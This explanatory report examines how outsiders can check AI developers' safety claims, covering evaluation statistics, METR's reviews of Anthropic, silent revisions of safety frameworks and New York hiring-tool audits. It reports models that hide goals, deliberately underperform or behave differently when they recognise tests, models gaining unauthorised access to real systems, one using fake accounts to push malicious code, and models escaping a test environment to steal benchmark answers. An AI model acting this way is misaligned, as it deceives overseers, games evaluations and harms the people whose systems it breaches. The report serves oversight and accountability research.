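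Cotra (2026), who works at METR, is more pessimistic in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. On this view, releasing the prompts behind a vague conclusion would help less than replacing it with several narrower ones.

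### Claims that something is absent

Many safety conclusions are claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal or the ability to help build a weapon. These are much harder to establish than claims that a model has something. One successful attempt proves that a model can break into a computer system, but a failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester gave it poor instructions or tools, or that the model deliberately performed badly.

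Hidden goals raise a further problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that conceals a goal throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Suppose that an evaluator starts with a probability p that the model has a hidden goal, and that the tests would expose such a goal with probability d. If models without hidden goals always pass, the probability after a clean result is:

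p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 5% and d is 40%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 3%. If the model conceals well enough that d is zero, the probability stays at 5% however many tests it passes. The tests themselves can't show which value of d is correct.

Researchers can estimate d by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise of this kind, in which teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the data. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

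Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if its evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept observations of a model's behaviour as enough to measure bias or show that an ability exists, but not to rule out deception or hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. In one study they cite, simple classifiers called probes used a model's internal activity to detect 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, probes would be hard to rely on in everyday use if deception were rare. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probes would flag nearly all of these but also about 10,000 honest answers, so only about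 one alarm in a hundred would be real. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a model can't run probes, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods are not yet mature enough to verify safety claims by themselves.

A search for past misbehaviour can also fail simply by missing some of the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for those in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering files for METR in August came across a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident.

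Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is far better evidence than the first search, but finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search's sensitivity, because a search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

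### When a model recognises a test

Even a carefully designed test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and that it misbehaves at a rate m in the rest. The published rate of misbehaviour, s, will be:

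s = (1 − r) × m

If the published misbehaviour rate is 1%, and the model recognised 80% of the tests and never misbehaved in those, its rate in the other tests was 5%. Test recognition also weakens results that show no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs with no misbehaviour put the 95% upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90% of those runs as tests, only 300 are informative, and the bound rises to 1 in 100.

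Applying this correction requires knowing r. A developer can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but the model may also notice without writing it down, so the count is only a minimum.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. A test score may therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on what the model believes about its situation.

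Experts can agree on what happened in a test but disagree about how to explain it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. But the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had recognised the test.

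A developer can deal with this by claiming less. Larkspur's developer, for example, might be tempted to write that "Larkspur 2.1 does not sabotage its users' work". A suitably restricted version would be:

"In 3,000 offline runs of our sabotage test, we saw no attempt at sabotage by Larkspur 2.1. In 2,100 runs it wrote that it might be in a test, and we don't know how often it noticed without writing it down. We can't infer from these results how often it would attempt sabotage in real use."

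The restricted version is less reassuring but testable. Someone with the transcripts could check both numbers and work out that the remaining 900 runs put the upper bound at about 1 in 300 at best.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's safety conclusions several times, and at least once they found a clear mistake. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model carried a very low risk of catastrophe. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also judged the survey too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about overall risk.

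METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case more formally. In the section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, Anthropic makes eight main claims. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Two of these reasons, Anthropic's experience with earlier models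 and its assessment of the current ones, depend partly on how models behave when observed, so a model that recognises tests would weaken both. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

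The reviewers had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions therefore affected what a careful reader would conclude. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

A company that rates a model's risk as low because its capabilities are limited has to make its case again for each stronger model, whereas good safeguards might work for several generations. Anthropic has sometimes carried a rating over from one model to the next. In July it rated Opus 5's alignment risk "very low", partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and had found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. By September it had raised its assessment to "low", citing uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. One of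 those incidents happened in January but was still undetected when Anthropic issued both "very low" ratings.

METR had far more access for its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it learned. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

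### Simula's analysis and checks on other companies

Reviewers can find problems by reading a document closely, without special access. The Norwegian research centre Simula did this in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models.

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or evaluation methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings not available to the public. A wealthy laboratory could afford the computing but would still lack the software, methods and settings. When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could have run any of the tests, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to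 comply with a US export control order.

Simula also objected that Anthropic had quietly reported declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. In tests reported in the card, AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm. The objection is fair, although "seven times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

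Simula also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Outsiders who got a lower score than Anthropic's might not know whether the published score was wrong or the safeguard had lowered their own.

Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for disclosing more about how its model compared with other companies' models and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about such leaks.

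Simula also checked OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and found similar declines in safety. The closest counterpart to METR's reviews is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the study assessed risk at the companies and did not review a published Google or OpenAI safety case claim by claim, the way METR did with Anthropic's.

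Anthropic has written out its arguments at length and let METR compare the public and private versions, which gives critics more to find. The greater number of published criticisms of Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that its documents are worse than other companies'.

### Reasons for withholding test material

Developers have several reasons for keeping test material secret. Each is a convincing reason to withhold some of the evidence behind a safety claim, but not all of it.

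| Reason | What it justifies withholding | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| The material could help someone cause harm | Questions about biological weapons, working cyberattacks | Number of questions, threshold, model version, judge's error rate |
| Publication would spoil the test | Prompts still in use | Scoring rules, sample prompts, retired tests |
| Competitors could use it | Research methods and the details of how AI speeds them up | Range of the estimate and how confident the company is in it |
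| It could help people or models evade safeguards | How monitoring works and where it fails | Share of planted incidents that monitoring caught |

The first reason is the strongest. It mainly applies to red-team summaries and claims about dangerous abilities, and rarely to employee surveys. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers show truly dangerous material to confidential reviewers.

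Developers may need to withhold the test prompts behind harmlessness and controllability claims, because a model that has trained on them may learn to pass without becoming safer. But tests go out of date. In a 22 September entry in the change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. A developer could release old prompts once it has replaced them, provided that they don't reveal the new ones.

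Anthropic gave the third reason for its redactions in November, saying they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This protects the company's business, but it is also a safety argument for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. It is a good reason to withhold a research method, but a weak one for telling the public "not yet by a factor of 2" while telling METR that the factor might well be higher, since the more cautious wording would have helped competitors very little.

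Evaluators also withhold material. Cotra acknowledges that when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Other researchers could therefore assess METR's reasoning but not rerun its analysis.

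## Published safety commitments and their revision

Safety frameworks mostly contain promises about models a developer has not built yet, rather than conclusions about models it has already tested. For example, a developer may promise to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous. Outsiders can later tell whether the developer kept a promise only if the wording specifies who must act, what event triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, and what outsiders will be able to see once they have done it.

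Published safety frameworks vary widely in how checkable their commitments are. xAI's December 2025 framework, quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures whether models lie. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the previous version read "will be updated".

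| Part of the promise | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | xAI | Not stated |
| Trigger | Deploying a system | Someone thinks an update is necessary |
| Action | Keep the dishonesty rate below half | Update the safety case, as an option |
| Deadline | Deployment | None |
| Visible sign | Score on MASK | None |

xAI's promise was precise enough that anyone with access to the model and the benchmark could test whether the company had kept it. The promise was still weak, because a model that lied in 49% of the test would have met its condition. Google DeepMind could keep its own promise without ever revising a safety case.

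Some triggers are precise, but outsiders can't tell when they have been met. Anthropic used to promise a full assessment of any model after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", its measure of the computing power and efficiency behind a model, but only Anthropic could calculate that figure. Meta's trigger was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and to check it an outsider would need to know what every other available tool could do.

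### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six others had made the same promise but had not published one.

The 65 criteria come mostly from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, from no mention to the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees can say exactly where.

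| Area | Median | Highest score | Best practice from all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. A company that copied the best wording any of the twelve had used for each criterion would score 54% (last column), three times the median. This weakens the excuse that better commitments are impossible to write.

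Companies did worst at analysing and evaluating risks, where ten of the twelve scored below 22%. None defined its maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such targets, there is no published number against which to check a company's later claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

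Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. This omission matters most for checkability because it affects whether outsiders would see the evidence.

These scores are for documents, and a company may behave much better or worse than its document suggests. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward promises that outsiders can't verify. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, partly for naming its encryption standards, which only someone inside the company could inspect. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came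 third.

### How Zhu measured silent revision

Anthropic's 34% applies to a framework that the company replaced in February 2026. Any company can replace its framework, and a company that loosens a promise before acting against the original wording has not broken it. Outsiders who want to hold companies to their frameworks therefore have to notice the revisions.

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much could be learned from the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The corpus covers the same twelve companies and contains 43 framework files, along with changelogs, announcements and "redlines" (marked-up copies showing every edit). A few of the files replaced earlier ones under the same version number. In early 2025, for example, Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the most capable ones, but still called the document version 1.1.

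Seven companies had published more than one version of their safety commitments. Zhu traced the changes across twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four pairs from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. This produced 710 commitments, counting any statement that commits a company to a practice, however weakly.

Each commitment was coded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or moved to another document. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section was not. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another was coded as weakened.

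The coding then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision. A change was "announced" if a reader would learn from the account which commitment had changed and in what direction. It was "partially announced" if the account named the commitment, or its general type, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become less frequent. A change was "silent" if the account identified neither the commitment nor its general type.

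There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose that Larkspur's developer revises its framework and makes ten material changes, weakening six commitments and strengthening four.

| | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
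| 6 weakened | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% |
| 4 strengthened | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |
| All 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6/10 = 60% | 3/10 = 30% |

The rates depend on what counts as one commitment. If another coder counted one silently deleted paragraph as three commitments instead of one, the total would rise to twelve and the strict rate to 67%.

### What the companies left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. They contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share not fully announced was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the share not announced at all was 30% (26% to 35%). Google DeepMind's latest revision had the lowest share not fully announced, 48%, and Microsoft's had the highest, 86%.

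These averages exclude xAI, the least forthcoming company. Zhu gave its four revisions no rate because xAI published no account of any of them. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

Long accounts of a revision didn't necessarily disclose most of its changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, explaining at length why it was loosening its promises to pause. But by the strict measure, it did not disclose 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. For example, it never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

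Redlines disclose changes better than prose accounts do. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, and Zhu traced one of these in full. The redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it omitted two by the strict measure. But a redline shows only that the words changed, so readers still have to find the material edits and work out whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

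Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including them lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes. These counts don't show whether the new commitments are worth as much as the old ones.

On the strict measure, weakenings were also more likely to be silent, at 70% (130 of 187) compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient measure the rates were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they more often mentioned a weakening without explaining it, as Larkspur's developer did.

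The gap on the strict measure has a p-value of 0.022, but the test treats every change as independent even though many come from the same revision. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which is some reassurance. But four of the eight had at most four strengthenings each, so a single change could shift the comparison a good deal.

Anthropic's Claude first coded the data under Zhu's written rules, and Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed a large share of it. Claude models also ran all the reliability checks, so the checks may miss the same errors as the first coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study. Agreement was weakest on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Two further Claude models agreed with the final codes at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual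 minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, many changes moved from silent to partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of a document instead of by commitment gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Companies therefore seem to leave around half or more of their material changes unexplained, but the share they don't mention at all is much less certain. Nobody has measured the same thing in another industry, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high. Zhu has published the files and every coding decision for others to check.

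### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", which strongly suggested that the promise applied. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card by 9 April.

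Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", the same answer it had given a week earlier. It later published a model card, but people had already been using the model without one.

Google's promise to publish a safety report specified who would act, what they would do and what would trigger it, and anyone could see whether the report existed. But it had no deadline, so critics could reasonably say that the report should come out with the model, while Google could say that it still planned to keep its word. Adding "on the day of release" would have settled the argument. OpenAI had a similar problem when it published the system card for Deep Research weeks after the product's first release.

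### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required. If so, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, which had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January.

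The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI lists several requirements, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". That line has no further condition, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, OpenAI mentions models that also have long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

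In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it had no evidence that this model had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because the disputed line would add very little if it applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response to a model that has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked category.

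OpenAI's own account also settles much of the factual question. In the system card, the company acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a safeguards report. It said that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, although it also said that its internal experts' judgement supported the results. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

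OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public outcome is known.

### A promise to halt development

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had promised in its framework that if a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

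Several safety experts thought the models had reached that level, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading pointed that way but saw room for dispute, because it wasn't clear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough for the part of the threshold that requires exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

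The incident also weakened OpenAI's February defence, at least for its newer models. Those models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

Even if everyone agreed that a model had reached the Critical level, outsiders would struggle to check OpenAI's promise to stop developing it, because they can't see whether development has stopped. The wording also allows OpenAI to resume once it has "specified" suitable safeguards, which could mean just writing them down, although the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A public notice of the dates when development stopped and restarted would provide the missing evidence.

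### Whether companies have a reason to be vague

Precise promises probably expose companies to more accusations that they broke them. OpenAI's critics built their case from particular lines in its framework, which nobody could do with wording like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create legal liability, but see this as the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. A company that makes vague commitments risks a low score in a study like theirs, which is a much smaller penalty than a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53.

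Precision can also protect a company. OpenAI faced a complaint from the Midas Project in February partly because its framework was unclear. The complaint would have been much weaker if the disputed line had included the condition about autonomy from the start.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that companies respond to this pressure by writing more vaguely. Zhu found that revisions repeatedly removed numbers from triggers and thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI-driven research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and said the revision had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic dropped its fourfold Effective Compute trigger, and Naver dropped a promise to reassess a system early if its performance had increased sixfold. In June 2026, xAI replaced its limit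 on dishonesty with a general statement about acceptable risk.

xAI's revision has the most suspicious timing. The company's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer included those thresholds. The timing doesn't establish a motive, because xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen.

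If legal risk were driving companies to weaken their commitments, the share of weakenings should have risen once SB 53 made frameworks binding. Instead, it fell from 78% in the revisions before January 2026 to 72% in those after. But twelve revisions are too few to rule out an effect, and companies knew the law was coming, so they could have weakened their commitments before it took effect.

Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit weakened commitments, neither of which requires anyone to have planned the omissions. People who write changelogs may describe the broad themes of a revision and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings are omitted more often than other changes. Organisations may also tend to advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen, which fits the pattern better.

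A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less in plain words. Meta used to state in its framework that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. In its 2026 changelog, Meta announced that it had changed this measure from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," so readers could see exactly which commitment it had dropped. OpenAI likewise said that it would make its intended condition about autonomy more explicit in future versions of its framework, which would make the promise easier to check and narrower than the one its critics thought it had made.

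## Disclosures about AI used in hiring and health care

Companies can leave numbers out of commitments they write themselves, but in hiring and health care, regulators have limited that freedom by listing facts that companies must disclose about AI they use on people. New York City makes employers publish statistics on how their hiring tools treat different groups. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has made suppliers of health-record software provide 31 facts about the software's predictive tools, but the government will drop this requirement on 28 December 2026.

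### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and then divides it by the highest rate of any group. Suppose that 400 men and 300 women apply for a job:

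| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the law's requirements, although it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

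The impact ratio does well on two parts of the test for a checkable claim because it has a legal definition and a value. If the summary includes the counts, anyone can recalculate the ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) checked 116 audits this way in *Auditing the Audits* and found tables in which the selection rate didn't match the counts beside it. They also found that 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This is impossible under the legal definition, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. These ratios usually appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

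Readers can catch such mistakes from the document alone. To check the counts, they would need the employer's application records, which the law doesn't make public.

### How a correct ratio can mislead

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose another 200 people applied for the job above without giving their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 135 out of 500, or 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 335 out of 500, or 67%. With the men's rate at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.34.

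Those extremes are unlikely, but an ordinary split could still change the conclusion. If the tool had advanced 25 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men among the 200, the women's rate would be 40% and the men's 52%. The true ratio would then be 0.77 instead of the published 0.90.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the researchers calculated the same kind of bounds. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%.

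An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which is a problem because each employer may set its own cut-off score.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 540 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

Employer B advances men at twice the rate of women, but it can post a ratio of 0.96 calculated entirely from correct numbers. Readers of real audits often can't detect this. Gerchick and colleagues frequently couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analysis.

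The median rule for scoring tools can also hide a disparity. If a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 255 men and 245 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 65 of them are men, the women's ratio for getting an interview is 0.54. The law requires only the figure at the median, though few employers with 1,000 applicants and time for 100 interviews would use the median as their cut-off.

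In small groups, a ratio can depend mostly on luck. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants regardless of race, and only four Native Hawaiians apply. There is a 31% chance that it will advance one or none of them, which would give a ratio of 0.5 or lower. The city therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but with 2,000 applicants, auditors could omit the ratio for a group of 39 people. Combining data from several years would give a more reliable figure for such groups, but would mix different versions of the tool.

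Sixteen percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too few records. Some auditors made up the applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 whether or not the tool is biased, so these audits can't detect bias.

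### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 to November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, largely because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing the 116 audits, and the reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared from its website before the team had saved a copy.

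The audits often lacked details a second tester would need. For 62% of them, the researchers couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for. For 86%, they couldn't find the date the employer first used it, although the law requires employers to disclose that date. The audits generally gave no version number, so few readers could tell whether a tool had changed from one year's audit to the next.

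In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Nobody could have produced this useful finding without the law. It also shows that at least some employers will publish unflattering numbers when the law requires it.

Vendors and auditors sometimes drew much stronger conclusions than their data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any data was missing. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

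To address these problems, they recommend that employers file audits in a public repository, in a machine-readable format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. They also recommend that auditors publish bounds that account for missing applicants and report disparities at every possible cut-off, not only at the median. An employer could do most of this without revealing how its tool works.

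### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

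Employers decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law, so the study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software even though only one of them needs an audit, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

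Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and they have different legal consequences.

| Possible reason | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
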